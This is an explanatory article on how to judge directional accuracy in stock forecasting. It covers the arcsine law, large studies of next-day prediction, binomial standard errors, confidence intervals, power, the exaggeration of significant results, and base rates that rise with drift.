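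The error is larger, and in the other direction, when the forecast works only on big days. Suppose moves are four times their usual size on one day in twenty, perhaps because of company earnings, and the forecast contains information on those days only. An overall correlation of 0.05 then requires a correlation of 0.33 on the big days, when the forecast is right 61% of the time. On all other days it is right half the time, so overall accuracy is 50.5%. This forecast could be worth more to a trader than one with 51.6% accuracy spread evenly over all days, because its advantage is on the days with the largest moves.

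Some predictors seem to contain more information about direction than about size. In *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, Brou and Luger (2026) compared lagged predictors with monthly US stock market returns. The short-term interest rate had a correlation of −0.097 with the return and −0.143 with the sign of the return. If the rate and the return were jointly normal, the correlation with the sign would be about 0.8 times the correlation with the return, or −0.077. A rule based on this rate might therefore do better on direction than the arcsine law predicts. But interest rates move slowly, and *(When) Do persistent predictors predict stock returns directionally?* argues that standard tests find directional predictability far too often with predictors like this.

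### Drift and volatility

Stock returns don't average exactly zero. The stock from the previous section, for example, has an average daily return of 0.04% and a standard deviation of 1.5%. If its returns follow a bell curve, it rises on 51.1% of days, so the always-up rule reaches that accuracy without any information about particular days.

If a signal has a correlation of 0.05 with returns, a forecast that combines it with the average return is right 51.8% of the time, compared with 51.6% when the average is zero. Drift adds only 0.2 points to the model's accuracy but 1.1 points to the baseline's. The model's excess accuracy is therefore about 0.75 points, less than half the 1.6 points that the arcsine law gives. Drift matters much more at longer horizons, where it can produce high accuracy by itself, as a later section explains.

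Drift also makes direction depend on volatility. Christoffersen and Diebold, in *Financial asset returns, direction-of-change forecasting, and volatility dynamics*, show that predictable volatility makes signs predictable whenever the expected return isn't zero. With an average return of 0.04%, the chance of a rise is 52.7% on a calm day with a standard deviation of 0.6%, and 50.5% on a turbulent day with a standard deviation of 3%. The better call is "up" on both days. Volatility is much easier to forecast than returns, and forecasting it can improve the estimated probability of a rise, but it can't improve directional accuracy over the always-up rule unless the expected return also changes sign. They also say that researchers are unlikely to find this kind of sign dependence in daily returns.

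### What large studies measure

*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) is the largest test of next-day direction. It tests simpler methods alongside two families of time-series foundation models, Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, which are large models trained on many kinds of data series so that they can forecast new ones. The models forecast each stock's next-day return in excess of the risk-free interest rate, using only its past returns. The test data contain 18.14 million stock-days from 10,170 US securities from 2001 to 2023. The researchers refitted the simpler methods every year on earlier data only, and averaged the 23 yearly accuracies.

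Directional accuracy ranged from 48.34% to 51.36% across the main models. A small version of Chronos, trained from scratch on US stock returns, scored highest, using the previous 252 or 512 days as input. The largest released version of Chronos scored 51.01% with 512 days of input, and additional training on financial data lowered this to 50.27%. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored between 50.94% and 51.16%. A linear regression designed to resist outliers beat all of these models, scoring above 51.8% at every input length, but its squared error was worse than CatBoost's.

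The accuracies below 50% probably aren't due to chance alone. Rahimikia and colleagues found that some released models ranked stocks in roughly the reverse of the correct order when given only five or 21 days of history. They suggest that the models extrapolate recent moves, while daily returns tend to reverse. Flipping the predictions of a model with 48.34% accuracy would raise its accuracy to about 51.7%, but a trader would have had to know in advance to flip them.

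The edge depends a lot on company size. Averaged over the four input lengths, CatBoost predicted the direction correctly 52.29% of the time on the smallest quarter of stocks and 50.80% on the largest quarter. Its R² on the small stocks was 0.57%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.075. The arcsine law gives an accuracy of 52.4% for that correlation, very close to the measured 52.29%. On the large stocks, R² was −0.37%, so CatBoost's squared error was higher than that of a zero forecast, even though its directional accuracy was above 50%.

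The study counts a return of exactly zero as a fall, and individual stocks may fall slightly more often than they rise on a typical day. A model that leans towards "down" could gain a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy without any skill at predicting which days a stock will fall, so 51% is an upper estimate of the edge.

An accuracy of 51% can be valuable when it applies to thousands of stocks. With 512 days of input, CatBoost was right 51.16% of the time. A portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts each day and bet against the lowest tenth returned 47% a year before trading costs, partly because it traded only on the strongest forecasts. Daily trading is expensive, though, and every strategy in the study's cost analysis lost money at the highest assumed cost, 0.40%. Both the simpler methods and the foundation models also performed worse towards the end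 of the sample, so an average over 2001 to 2023 probably overstates the edge available now.

*Directional Predictability of Daily Stock Returns*, a smaller study by Becker and Leschinski (2018), found similar accuracies on large companies. The Leibniz University Hannover working paper used daily classifiers, which are models that predict "up" or "down" directly. Macrosynergy's summary, *Directional predictability of daily equity returns*, gives their hit rates as between 50.5% and 52%.

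Becker and Leschinski studied the 30 stocks that were in the Dow Jones Industrial Average on January 1, 1996. Using the list from the start of the period avoids leaving out companies that later did badly, as a list of today's members would. They used data from 1996 to 2003 to select from 24 possible predictors, including recent returns, market volatility and interest rates. They then forecast each next day's direction from 2004 to January 2017, re-estimating the models as they went. The forecasts cover at most about 99,000 stock-days.

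Logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, had the highest accuracy, at 51.99%. A more flexible additive model scored 51.35%, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 50.51%. The benchmark forecasts scored between 50.03% and 50.86%. Logistic regression therefore beat the best benchmark by only 1.1 percentage points, and the random forest did worse than that benchmark. Becker and Leschinski report that the predictability was statistically significant and that trading on it was profitable after bid-ask spreads. They attribute the weaker results of the machine-learning methods to overfitting, which is plausible because there is so little signal to learn.

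Saidd's comparison of nine deep-learning architectures found essentially no edge. It used hourly prices for four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four stock indices (the Dow Jones, S&P 500, NASDAQ 100 and DAX), but no individual stocks. The models forecast four and 24 hours ahead, using only past prices and trading volumes. Of the 918 experiments, 270 selected model settings and 648 were final training runs (nine models on 12 series, at two horizons, with three random starting points each).

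Accuracy averaged 50.08% and stayed within a percentage point of 50% throughout. The best result was on stock indices four hours ahead, and the worst was on cryptocurrencies at the same horizon. All 648 final runs use the same 12 test periods of about 4,500 forecast windows each, so they provide less evidence than 648 independent tests would. Repeating a run with a new random start adds no market data. The score is also based on hour-to-hour changes within each forecast path, so the arcsine law can't convert it into a correlation with the total move. The results are good evidence that these models, trained on squared error with only prices and volumes, don't predict the next hour's direction, but much weaker evidence that it can't be predicted at all.

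| Study | What the models forecast | Horizon | Test sample | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahimikia and colleagues | 10,170 US securities | 1 day | 18.14 million stock-days, 2001–2023 | 48.3% to 51.4% for the main models; over 51.8% for a linear regression |
| Becker and Leschinski | 30 Dow Jones stocks | 1 day | At most about 99,000 stock-days, 2004–2017 | 50.5% to 52.0% |
| Saidd | 12 currency, cryptocurrency and index series | 4 and 24 hours | About 4,500 windows per series and horizon | 49.6% to 50.9%, average 50.1% |

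Forecasts of hourly returns may have a somewhat larger edge when they rank stocks against each other. Wan and colleagues found that their combined training loss nearly tripled the forecast correlation across 1,000 US stocks. If the correlation rose from a hypothetical 0.04 to 0.12, accuracy would rise from 51.3% to 53.8% under the arcsine law. Accuracy here means correctly predicting whether a stock beats the average stock in that hour, not whether its price rises.

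### A plausible range for next-day direction

For next-day forecasts of stocks or a major index, scored on every day over several years, a real signal should give an accuracy of roughly 50.5% to 52.5%. Accuracy should be near the top of that range for small companies and near the bottom for large ones. An accuracy of 53% would be unusually strong. The most likely explanations for an accuracy above 55% are a short test period, a rising market, selection among many models, or the use of information that wouldn't have been available when the forecast was due.

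The arcsine law shows why the cut-off should be so low. The last column of the table gives the annualized Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. The calculation assumes that the trader buys one asset on every "up" forecast and bets against it on every "down" forecast, always with the same amount of money and without trading costs. For comparison, holding the stock with a 0.04% average return has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4.

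| Daily directional accuracy | Correlation needed | R² | Yearly Sharpe ratio, one asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.06 | 0.4% | 0.8 |
| 53% | 0.09 | 0.9% | 1.2 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 2.4% | 2.0 |
| 57% | 0.22 | 4.8% | 2.8 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 9.5% | 4.0 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% | 8.4 |

According to Pfeffer and colleagues, machine-learning models achieve an R² of at most a few percent on unseen returns. Even an R² of 3% gives a directional accuracy of 55.5%. Trading a large index is also cheap, so investors would quickly trade on a signal that was right 57% of the time until its edge disappeared.

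Several papers claim accuracies above this range. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction* (2025) reports 56.99% and cites earlier results of 56% to 58.1% on American, Turkish and Chinese stocks. It attributes the 56% to Fischer and Krauss's study of S&P 500 companies. *High-performance stock index trading* (2019) notes that the trading returns in that study were close to zero over the last five years of its test period, which ended in 2015. Even if the edge was real at first, it had probably disappeared by those years.

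The same 2019 paper describes a study by Zhong and Enke that reached 58.1% directional accuracy on the S&P 500 over 377 days, with no naive baseline. The standard error for 377 forecasts is about 2.6 points. The index also rose strongly over that period, which ended in May 2013, so always predicting a rise would probably have scored several points above 50%. Luck and the rising market could account for most of the study's margin over 50%.

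Neither luck nor drift explains accuracies around 70% over hundreds of daily forecasts. To reach the 70.5% on Germany's DAX index from the previous section, a forecast would need a correlation of 0.60 with the next day's return. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, tested models on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Over the last 800 trading days, Chen's logistic regression was right 71.09% of the time, against 52.57% for the always-up rule.

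Chen's models forecast whether the day's closing price will be above the previous day's close, but they make the forecast after seeing that day's opening price. By then, the overnight move has already happened. Suppose overnight and daytime moves are independent and normally distributed, and the overnight move accounts for 38% of the variance of the daily return. The correlation between the overnight move and the whole day's return is then the square root of 0.38, or 0.62. A rule that predicts "up" whenever the market opens higher would be right 71% of the time without forecasting anything about the trading day. That rule is the fair baseline for Chen's task, and it is much harder to beat than always predicting a rise.

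## How far the figure moves by chance

A forecaster with a real edge on next-day prices is probably right 51% or 52% of the time. Over a year of trading days, luck typically moves a hit rate by about three points, so a skilled forecaster can easily score below 50%, and coin flips will sometimes score above 55%. The figures below assume that forecasts are independent and that a forecaster without skill is right half the time. Real stock forecasts usually break both assumptions, mostly in ways that make a high score weaker evidence of skill, so these figures are close to a best case.

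### The standard error

Give each forecast a score of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Let $p$ be the true hit rate, meaning the share the forecaster would get right over an endless run of similar forecasts. A single score averages $p$, and its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of hits in $n$ forecasts has a variance of $np(1-p)$. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by $n$, and dividing by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

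$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. It is only half a percent smaller at 55%, so the value of $p$ hardly matters here. Halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts.

| Forecasts | Daily record | Standard error (points) | 95% band around 50% | Hits needed for one-sided 5% | Chance that a coin gets that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
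| 20 | 1 month | 11.2 | 28.1% to 71.9% | 15 (75.0%) | 2.1% |
| 60 | 3 months | 6.5 | 37.3% to 62.7% | 37 (61.7%) | 4.6% |
| 125 | 6 months | 4.5 | 41.2% to 58.8% | 73 (58.4%) | 3.7% |
| 250 | 1 year | 3.2 | 43.8% to 56.2% | 139 (55.6%) | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 4 years | 1.6 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 527 (52.7%) | 4.7% |
| 2,500 | 10 years | 1.0 | 48.0% to 52.0% | 1,292 (51.7%) | 4.8% |

The 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 50%, and a coin's hit rate lands inside it about 95% of the time. The hits needed come from the exact binomial distribution. A coin gets $k$ or more hits in $n$ forecasts with probability

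$$P(X\ge k)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}$$

The threshold is the smallest $k$ for which this probability is at most 5%. With 60 forecasts, coin flips produce 37 or more hits 4.6% of the time and 36 or more nearly 8% of the time, so the threshold is 37. With 60 or more forecasts, the thresholds are below the top of the 95% band because a one-sided test puts the whole 5% at the top, while the band leaves 2.5% at each end. With 20 forecasts, coin flips produce 14 or more hits (70%) nearly 6% of the time, so the threshold is the next whole number, 15, which is above the band.

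For 250 daily forecasts, the threshold of 55.6% is higher than any accuracy found in large studies of next-day direction. A forecaster can therefore pass this test in one year only with an implausibly large edge or some luck. A forecaster with a true accuracy of 53%, which would be unusually good, scores below 50% in about 16% of years. Guessing by coin flip would outscore that forecaster in about 24% of years.

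Short records are still common. *PriceSeer* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six large language models on forecasting the prices of 110 US stocks three, five and ten trading days ahead. The 95% band for 110 coin flips is 40.7% to 59.3%. At five and ten days, all twelve hit rates fell inside it. At three days, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 69% and GPT-5 scored 62%, all outside the band. But the price histories end in early November 2025, so each score covers a single stretch of a few days. Stocks tend to move together, so a band that assumes independent forecasts is too narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the two highest scores at three days and tied for the lowest at ten days, with 46%, as one would expect if most of the differences between models were noise.

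Fiévet and Sornette (2017), in *Decision trees unearth return sign correlation in the S&P 500*, used decision trees, which sort past days into groups and predict the more common direction in each group. They set a minimum group size from the standard error, calculating that a group needs at least 100 days for a 55% share of rises to be one standard deviation from 50%. They added that the minimum should be as large as possible. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold, since a fair coin gives 55 or more heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time.

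### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that captures the true hit rate in 95% of repeated test periods. It is more informative than a p-value because it also shows how large or small the edge could be. The textbook version, which statisticians call the Wald interval, uses the observed hit rate $h$:

$$h \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

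The Wald interval's standard error is calculated from the observed hit rate $h$. In a short record, $h$ can be far from the true rate, which makes the standard error wrong too. If nine of ten forecasts are hits, the interval runs from 71% to 109%.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 50%, the interval contains it 89.1% of the time with ten observations, 95.1% with 17, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. This coverage jumps around because the number of hits has to be a whole number, so a few more forecasts can make the interval less reliable.

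The Wilson interval fixes most of this by asking a slightly different question: for which true rates $p$ would the observed rate be within 1.96 standard errors? The standard error now comes from each candidate $p$ instead of from $h$. This means solving

$$(h-p)^2=z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

for $p$, with $z=1.96$. The two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{h+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{h(1-h)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

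The midpoint of the interval is the number of hits plus 1.92, divided by the number of forecasts plus 3.84, which puts it a little closer to 50% than the observed rate. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, simplified this by adding two hits and two misses to the record and then using the Wald formula.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, contains every $p$ that an exact binomial test would not reject. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, but this makes it wider. Agresti and Coull averaged the coverage over all possible true rates and, with 30 observations, found 87.5% for Wald, 95.2% for Wilson and 97.3% for exact intervals.

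| Record | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 (60%) | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |
| 15 of 20 (75%) | 56% to 94% | 53% to 89% | 51% to 91% |
| 37 of 60 (61.7%) | 49% to 74% | 49% to 73% | 48% to 74% |
| 139 of 250 (55.6%) | 49% to 62% | 49% to 62% | 49% to 62% |

The choice of interval matters for the 20-forecast record but hardly at all for a year of daily forecasts. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for up to 40 observations, and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger samples because it is simpler.

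The last two records just pass the one-sided 5% test, but their 95% intervals include 50%. The results are consistent because a one-sided 5% test corresponds to the lower end of a 90% interval, which is narrower than a 95% interval. A paper that reports a one-sided p-value beside a 95% interval should explain this, or readers may think one of them is wrong.

*Evaluating the Predictive Validity of ICT's Accumulation-Manipulation-Distribution (AMD) Model* (2026) uses Wilson intervals in its test of a chart-reading method on NASDAQ-100 futures, which splits the signals into six groups of 33 to 153. Buy signals during uptrends were right 61.6% of the time across 112 signals, giving an interval of 52.4% to 70.1%. A hit rate at the bottom of that range would be good but believable, while one at the top would be extraordinary. The record is therefore much better evidence that the true rate is above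 50% than that it is close to 62%. For the smallest group, with 33 signals and a 42.4% hit rate, the interval runs from 27% to 59%.

Cheung's benchmark began with an early directional accuracy of 77.8% on about 45 test windows. The Wilson interval for 35 hits out of 45 is 64% to 87%. This excludes 50% but includes the 70.4% that the always-up rule later scored when Cheung recreated the test on a much larger set of stocks.

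### How many forecasts it takes

The same standard error gives the length of record needed to detect an edge. Call the true edge over 50% $\delta$, so a 53% forecaster has $\delta=0.03$. To be significant at the one-sided 5% level, the hit rate must be at least 1.645 standard errors above 50%. To get there 80% of the time, the true rate must be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold, because a bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its centre. So the edge has to be 2.487 standard errors:

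$$\delta = 2.487\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\left(\frac{1.243}{\delta}\right)^2\approx\frac{1.55}{\delta^2}$$

This calculation uses the normal approximation, as does the derivation in *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. The approximation is good at these sizes. For a forecaster who is right 55% of the time, it gives a required sample of about 620 forecasts, and the exact binomial calculation with 620 gives a threshold of 331 hits and a power of 80%.

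The table gives the chance that a forecaster passes the exact one-sided test at several record lengths, and the length needed for 80% power.

| True accuracy | 60 forecasts | 250 | 1,000 | 2,500 | Forecasts for 80% power | Years of daily data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 6% | 8% | 15% | 25% | 15,500 | 62 |
| 52% | 9% | 14% | 34% | 63% | 3,900 | 15.5 |
| 53% | 11% | 22% | 59% | 91% | 1,700 | 7 |
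| 55% | 18% | 45% | 93% | over 99% | 620 | 2.5 |

A forecaster whose true accuracy is 53% passes a one-year test only about a fifth of the time. Even a forecaster with 55% accuracy, which would be remarkable in a large stock market, fails more often than not. A failed one-year test is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no useful edge. The 62 years needed to detect 51% accuracy on a single stock are longer than most price histories, and the market would change a lot in that time.

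The general formula is 6.18 times the variance of a single forecast's score, divided by the squared edge. A hit-or-miss score has a variance of 0.25, which gives the 1.55. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast prediction markets, uses the same significance level and power but scores probabilities against the market's own. Under its assumptions, the variance is 0.0225, and detecting an edge of 0.02 on its scale takes about 350 predictions, or 50 rounds of seven markets. The two edges are in different units, so needing fewer predictions doesn't mean prediction markets are easier to beat.

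Forecasting more often reduces the effect of chance over a short test period. Kitron and Wengrowicz (2026), in *Short-horizon mean reversion in cryptocurrency markets*, forecast the direction of bitcoin's price every 15 minutes and were right 52.3% of the time over 33,312 forecasts. The standard error is 0.27 points, so the result is more than eight standard errors above 50%. Detecting an edge of that size with 80% power takes about 2,900 forecasts. That is 30 days of forecasts for bitcoin, which trades around the clock, compared with nearly 12 years of daily stock forecasts. They count intervals with no price change as falls, so 50% is not quite the right benchmark, but a ranking measure that doesn't depend on the share of rises also showed a clear edge. The edge was too small to trade on, peaking at about 0.013% per trade before costs across the markets they studied, while the cheapest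 round trip cost 0.05%.

Long horizons leave few trades to test. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, checked the power of a planned comparison of trading strategies on 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds before running it. Each strategy had to hold a position for at least 30 days, so the 322-day training window allowed at most 13 trades. Zheng's criterion requires 93 trades when the average gain is 1.25% and the standard deviation is 6%. Zheng estimated that settling the comparison would take roughly 37 years of data and switched to simulations with known answers. The criterion puts the average gain two standard errors above zero, which gives only about 50% power in a standard two-sided test, so even with 93 trades the test would miss a real gain of that size about half the time.

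Pooling forecasters also increases the number of forecasts. *Directional accuracy tests of long-term interest rate forecasts* (2003) applied a binomial test to one-year forecasts from a panel of economists, published in *The Wall Street Journal*. Few individual economists beat chance at the 5% level, but the panel's pooled record did. This would be expected if many of them had a small edge but records too short to prove it. The pooled result is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, though, because economists who forecast the same interest rate for the same year are often right or wrong together.

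### Why the records that pass look too good

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. A record of 250 forecasts needs a hit rate of at least 55.6% to pass, so a 53% forecaster can pass only in a year when luck adds at least 2.6 points. The table gives the chance of passing and the average hit rate among the records that pass, for several true accuracies.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing (250 forecasts) | Average score among passing records | Apparent edge divided by true edge |
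|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 56.7% | no true edge |
| 51% | 8% | 56.8% | 6.8 |
| 52% | 14% | 57.0% | 3.5 |
| 53% | 22% | 57.2% | 2.4 |
| 55% | 45% | 57.8% | 1.6 |

Among one-year records that pass, a coin and a 53% forecaster have almost the same scores. Skill makes a pass more likely, but the size of a passing score is very little guide to how much skill there is. Passing scores overstate accuracy less as the record grows. A 53% forecaster's passing records average 54.0% with 1,000 forecasts and 53.2% with 2,500.

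Gelman and Carlin call this factor the exaggeration ratio in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). They recommend calculating it both before and after a study, using a plausible effect size from outside the data because the study's own estimate is in doubt. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, against 48% for other parents. The difference had a standard error of 3.3 points, about the same as that of a hit rate over 250 forecasts. Earlier research suggested that any real difference would be well under one point. Even if the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result would overstate it by a factor of eight on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

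A stock forecaster with 51% accuracy and a one-year record is in nearly the same position. Gelman and Carlin use two-sided tests, which also count significantly bad results, and those results produce the wrong signs. A one-sided test of skill never reports significantly bad results, but a researcher who flips a model's predictions because it scored 43% is making the same mistake.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the exaggeration always gets worse as power falls. They also proved that confidence intervals stop working as advertised once a reader looks only at significant results from tests with less than 50% power. For a 53% forecaster with 250 forecasts, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 83% of the records that are significant in a two-sided test. For a 51% forecaster the figure is about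 41%. Medicine has the same trouble: *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that a clinical trial with the median power, 13%, overstates the effect 2.9 times on average when it reaches significance.

The remedy that van Zwet and Cator recommend is to shrink the estimate towards zero. Suppose that true edges across forecasters follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$. The best estimate of one forecaster's edge is then the observed edge multiplied by

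$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}$$

With $\tau$ at 1.5 points, which is consistent with the accuracies that large studies find, the multiplier for 250 forecasts is 2.25/(2.25 + 10), or 0.18, so a record of 57.2% becomes an estimate of 51.3%. For 2,500 forecasts the multiplier is 0.69, and a record of 53% becomes an estimate of 52.1%. Someone who thinks large edges are common will choose a larger $\tau$ and shrink less. Not shrinking at all is equivalent to assuming that an edge of 20 points is as likely as an edge of one, which is implausible for stock forecasts.

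All of this applies to a single model with a single test. Choosing the best of many models adds a further upward bias.

### What counting signs throws away

Testing directional accuracy requires so many forecasts partly because the measure ignores the sizes of the forecasts and the returns. A test of the correlation between forecasts and returns uses the sizes as well as the signs.

The arcsine law makes it possible to compare the two tests. For a small correlation $r$, the edge in directional accuracy is about $r/\pi$. Dividing by the standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ gives the expected size of the directional test statistic, in standard errors:

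$$z_{\text{direction}}\approx\frac{r/\pi}{0.5/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{2}{\pi}\,r\sqrt{n}$$

When the true correlation is small, the sample correlation $r$ has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its test statistic is about $r\sqrt{n}$. The test statistic for directional accuracy is $2/\pi$, or 64%, as large. Both grow with $\sqrt{n}$, so the correlation test needs $(2/\pi)^2$, or about 41%, as many observations to reach the same power.

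A normally distributed variable has a correlation of 0.80 with its own sign. Replacing the return with its sign therefore multiplies the correlation between forecast and return by 0.80, and replacing the forecast with its sign multiplies it by about 0.80 again, which gives the factor of 0.64.

This result goes back to Blomqvist's *On a Measure of Dependence Between two Random Variables* (1950), which gave 41% as the efficiency of a test that counts how often two variables fall on the same side of their medians. Directional accuracy is the same count with zero in place of the medians. Croux and Dehon's *Robustness versus efficiency for nonparametric correlation measures* derives the variances of both estimates, and its formulas give the same ratio when the true correlation is zero.

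For a 53% forecaster, the correlation between forecasts and returns is 0.094. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 700 forecasts, or 2.8 years of daily data, while the hit-rate test needs 1,700. Over a single year, the correlation test detects this forecaster about 44% of the time, twice as often as the hit-rate test. Detecting a 51% forecaster with the correlation test at the same power takes 25 years. A third test uses the trading profit from a fixed position size, which depends on the size of the return but only the sign of the forecast. It needs about 1,100 forecasts to detect the 53% forecaster.

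The 0.41 figure is for jointly normal forecasts and returns, but real returns have more extreme days. Croux and Dehon simulated samples of 200 observations, and when 5% were outliers, the ordinary correlation had the largest error of all the estimators they compared, including counting signs. Rank correlations, which replace each value by its position in the sorted list, are a good compromise between the two. Molzon and Pinelis (2009), in *Monotonicity properties of the asymptotic relative efficiency between common correlation statistics*, report that for normal data with near-zero correlation, a rank test needs only about 10% more observations than the ordinary correlation test, while counting signs needs about 150% more. A researcher who has the numerical forecasts can easily report a rank correlation beside the hit rate, but a reader can't recover the lost information from the hit rate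 alone.

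## Why 50 percent is often the wrong benchmark

Stock indices tend to rise, so always predicting a rise usually scores above 50%, the benchmark in most of the calculations so far. The score of this always-up rule, called the base rate, depends on the horizon, the stocks and the years in the test period.

### How drift grows with the horizon

Suppose an index's log returns have a yearly mean of $\mu$ and a yearly standard deviation (its volatility) of $\sigma$. Assume also that they follow a bell curve and that returns in different periods are independent. Over $h$ years, the mean return is $\mu h$. The variance also grows in proportion to $h$, so the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$, and the return is

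$$R=\mu h+\sigma\sqrt{h}\,z$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The index rises when $z$ is above $-\mu\sqrt{h}/\sigma$. The bell curve is symmetric, so the probability of this is

$$P(R>0)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{h}}{\sigma}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The drift grows in proportion to the horizon but the noise grows only with its square root, so the base rate rises with the horizon. The table uses a mean of 8% a year and a volatility of 16%.

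| Horizon | Mean return | Standard deviation | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.03% | 1.0% | 51.3% |
| 1 month | 0.67% | 4.6% | 55.7% |
| 6 months | 4% | 11.3% | 63.8% |
| 1 year | 8% | 16% | 69.1% |
| 5 years | 40% | 35.8% | 86.8% |

A forecaster who is right about 56% of months looks good next to a coin but is only as good as the always-up rule.

The formula underestimates how often daily returns are positive. According to Crestmont Research's *Stock Yo Yo* (2025), the S&P 500 rose on 53.7% of days from 1951 to 2024. Part of the gap probably arises because most days are calmer than a bell curve with the same standard deviation implies, and drift has more influence on whether the index rises on a calm day.

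The base rate also changes a lot from year to year. The S&P 500 rose on 59.7% of days in 2019 and 43.0% in 2022. Over a year of daily forecasts, accuracy must reach 55.6% to be significantly above 50% in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Always predicting a rise would have met that threshold in four of the six years from 2019 to 2024, but its accuracy in 2022 would have been seven points below 50%.

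### Single stocks

A typical single stock has a much lower base rate than an index. CFA Institute's *Unlocking Stock Market Success* (2024) describes a study by Hendrik Bessembinder in which the median monthly return of individual stocks was zero. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) found that most US stocks since 1926 had returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills, and that the best 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain.

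Compounding explains much of this. If a stock's price grows by an average of $m$ a year with volatility $\sigma$, its average log return is about $m-\sigma^2/2$, because a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to undo. With 8% growth and 40% volatility, that is 0.08 − 0.08 = 0. If log returns follow a bell curve, the stock has a 50% chance of being higher at any horizon, even though a large group of such stocks would grow by about 8% a year. CXO Advisory reports similar figures from Bessembinder's data, in which individual stocks beat Treasury bills in 47.8% of months, 51.6% of years and 49.5% of ten-year periods.

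A 50% benchmark can be about right for a random sample of all stocks. It is usually too low for a sample of today's large companies, because companies get into major indexes by growing. A researcher has to measure the base rate of price rises for the exact forecasts in the test.

### Volatility and the sign of returns

Christoffersen and Diebold describe in *Financial asset returns, direction-of-change forecasting, and volatility dynamics* how predictable volatility makes the sign of returns predictable too. The formula also gives the size of this effect. If the expected return stays constant at $\mu$ while volatility changes over time, the chance of a rise is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma_t)$, where $\sigma_t$ is the volatility expected for the coming period.

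The table compares a calm market with 10% annual volatility and a turbulent one with 25%. The mean return is 8% a year in both.

| Horizon | Chance of a rise, calm | Chance of a rise, turbulent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 52.0% | 50.8% |
| 1 month | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| 3 months | 65.5% | 56.4% |
| 1 year | 78.8% | 62.6% |

Christoffersen and Diebold expect researchers to find this effect at intermediate horizons, not in daily or annual returns, and warn that traditional market-timing tests will probably miss it. At one day, the drift is so small next to the noise that calm and turbulent markets have nearly the same chance of a rise. The difference in the one-year row is large, but it relies on a forecaster knowing a year ahead how volatile the market will be. Calm and turbulent spells tend to average out over a year, so forecasts of yearly volatility vary much less than that row implies.

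The best prediction is still "up" in every row, so volatility forecasts can help an investor decide how much to buy without raising directional accuracy.

Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006), in *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*, tried to use the effect on 20 stock indices, 17 national and three regional or global. They forecast the probability of a rise over one, two and three months from 1994 to mid-2004. Their baseline was the share of rises in all earlier periods, which is useful because a forecaster could have known it at the time.

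The main score was the average absolute gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. On this score the volatility models beat the baseline in just under half of cases, and every gain was very small. The models did worse on the more common Brier score, which squares the gap, although for the US index they beat the baseline by about 3% at two and three months.

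The results looked better in the calmest third of periods, where the models beat the baseline on the absolute score in all but two markets. Two things weaken this evidence. The absolute score rewards exaggeration. If the true chance of a rise is 60%, a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.40 and the correct forecast scores 0.48, where lower is better. The researchers also chose the calm periods using realised volatility, which a forecaster doesn't know in advance. Markets tend to be calm when they are rising, so optimistic forecasts would score well in those periods anyway. The models and the baseline mostly predicted the same direction.

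### A model that scored almost 80%

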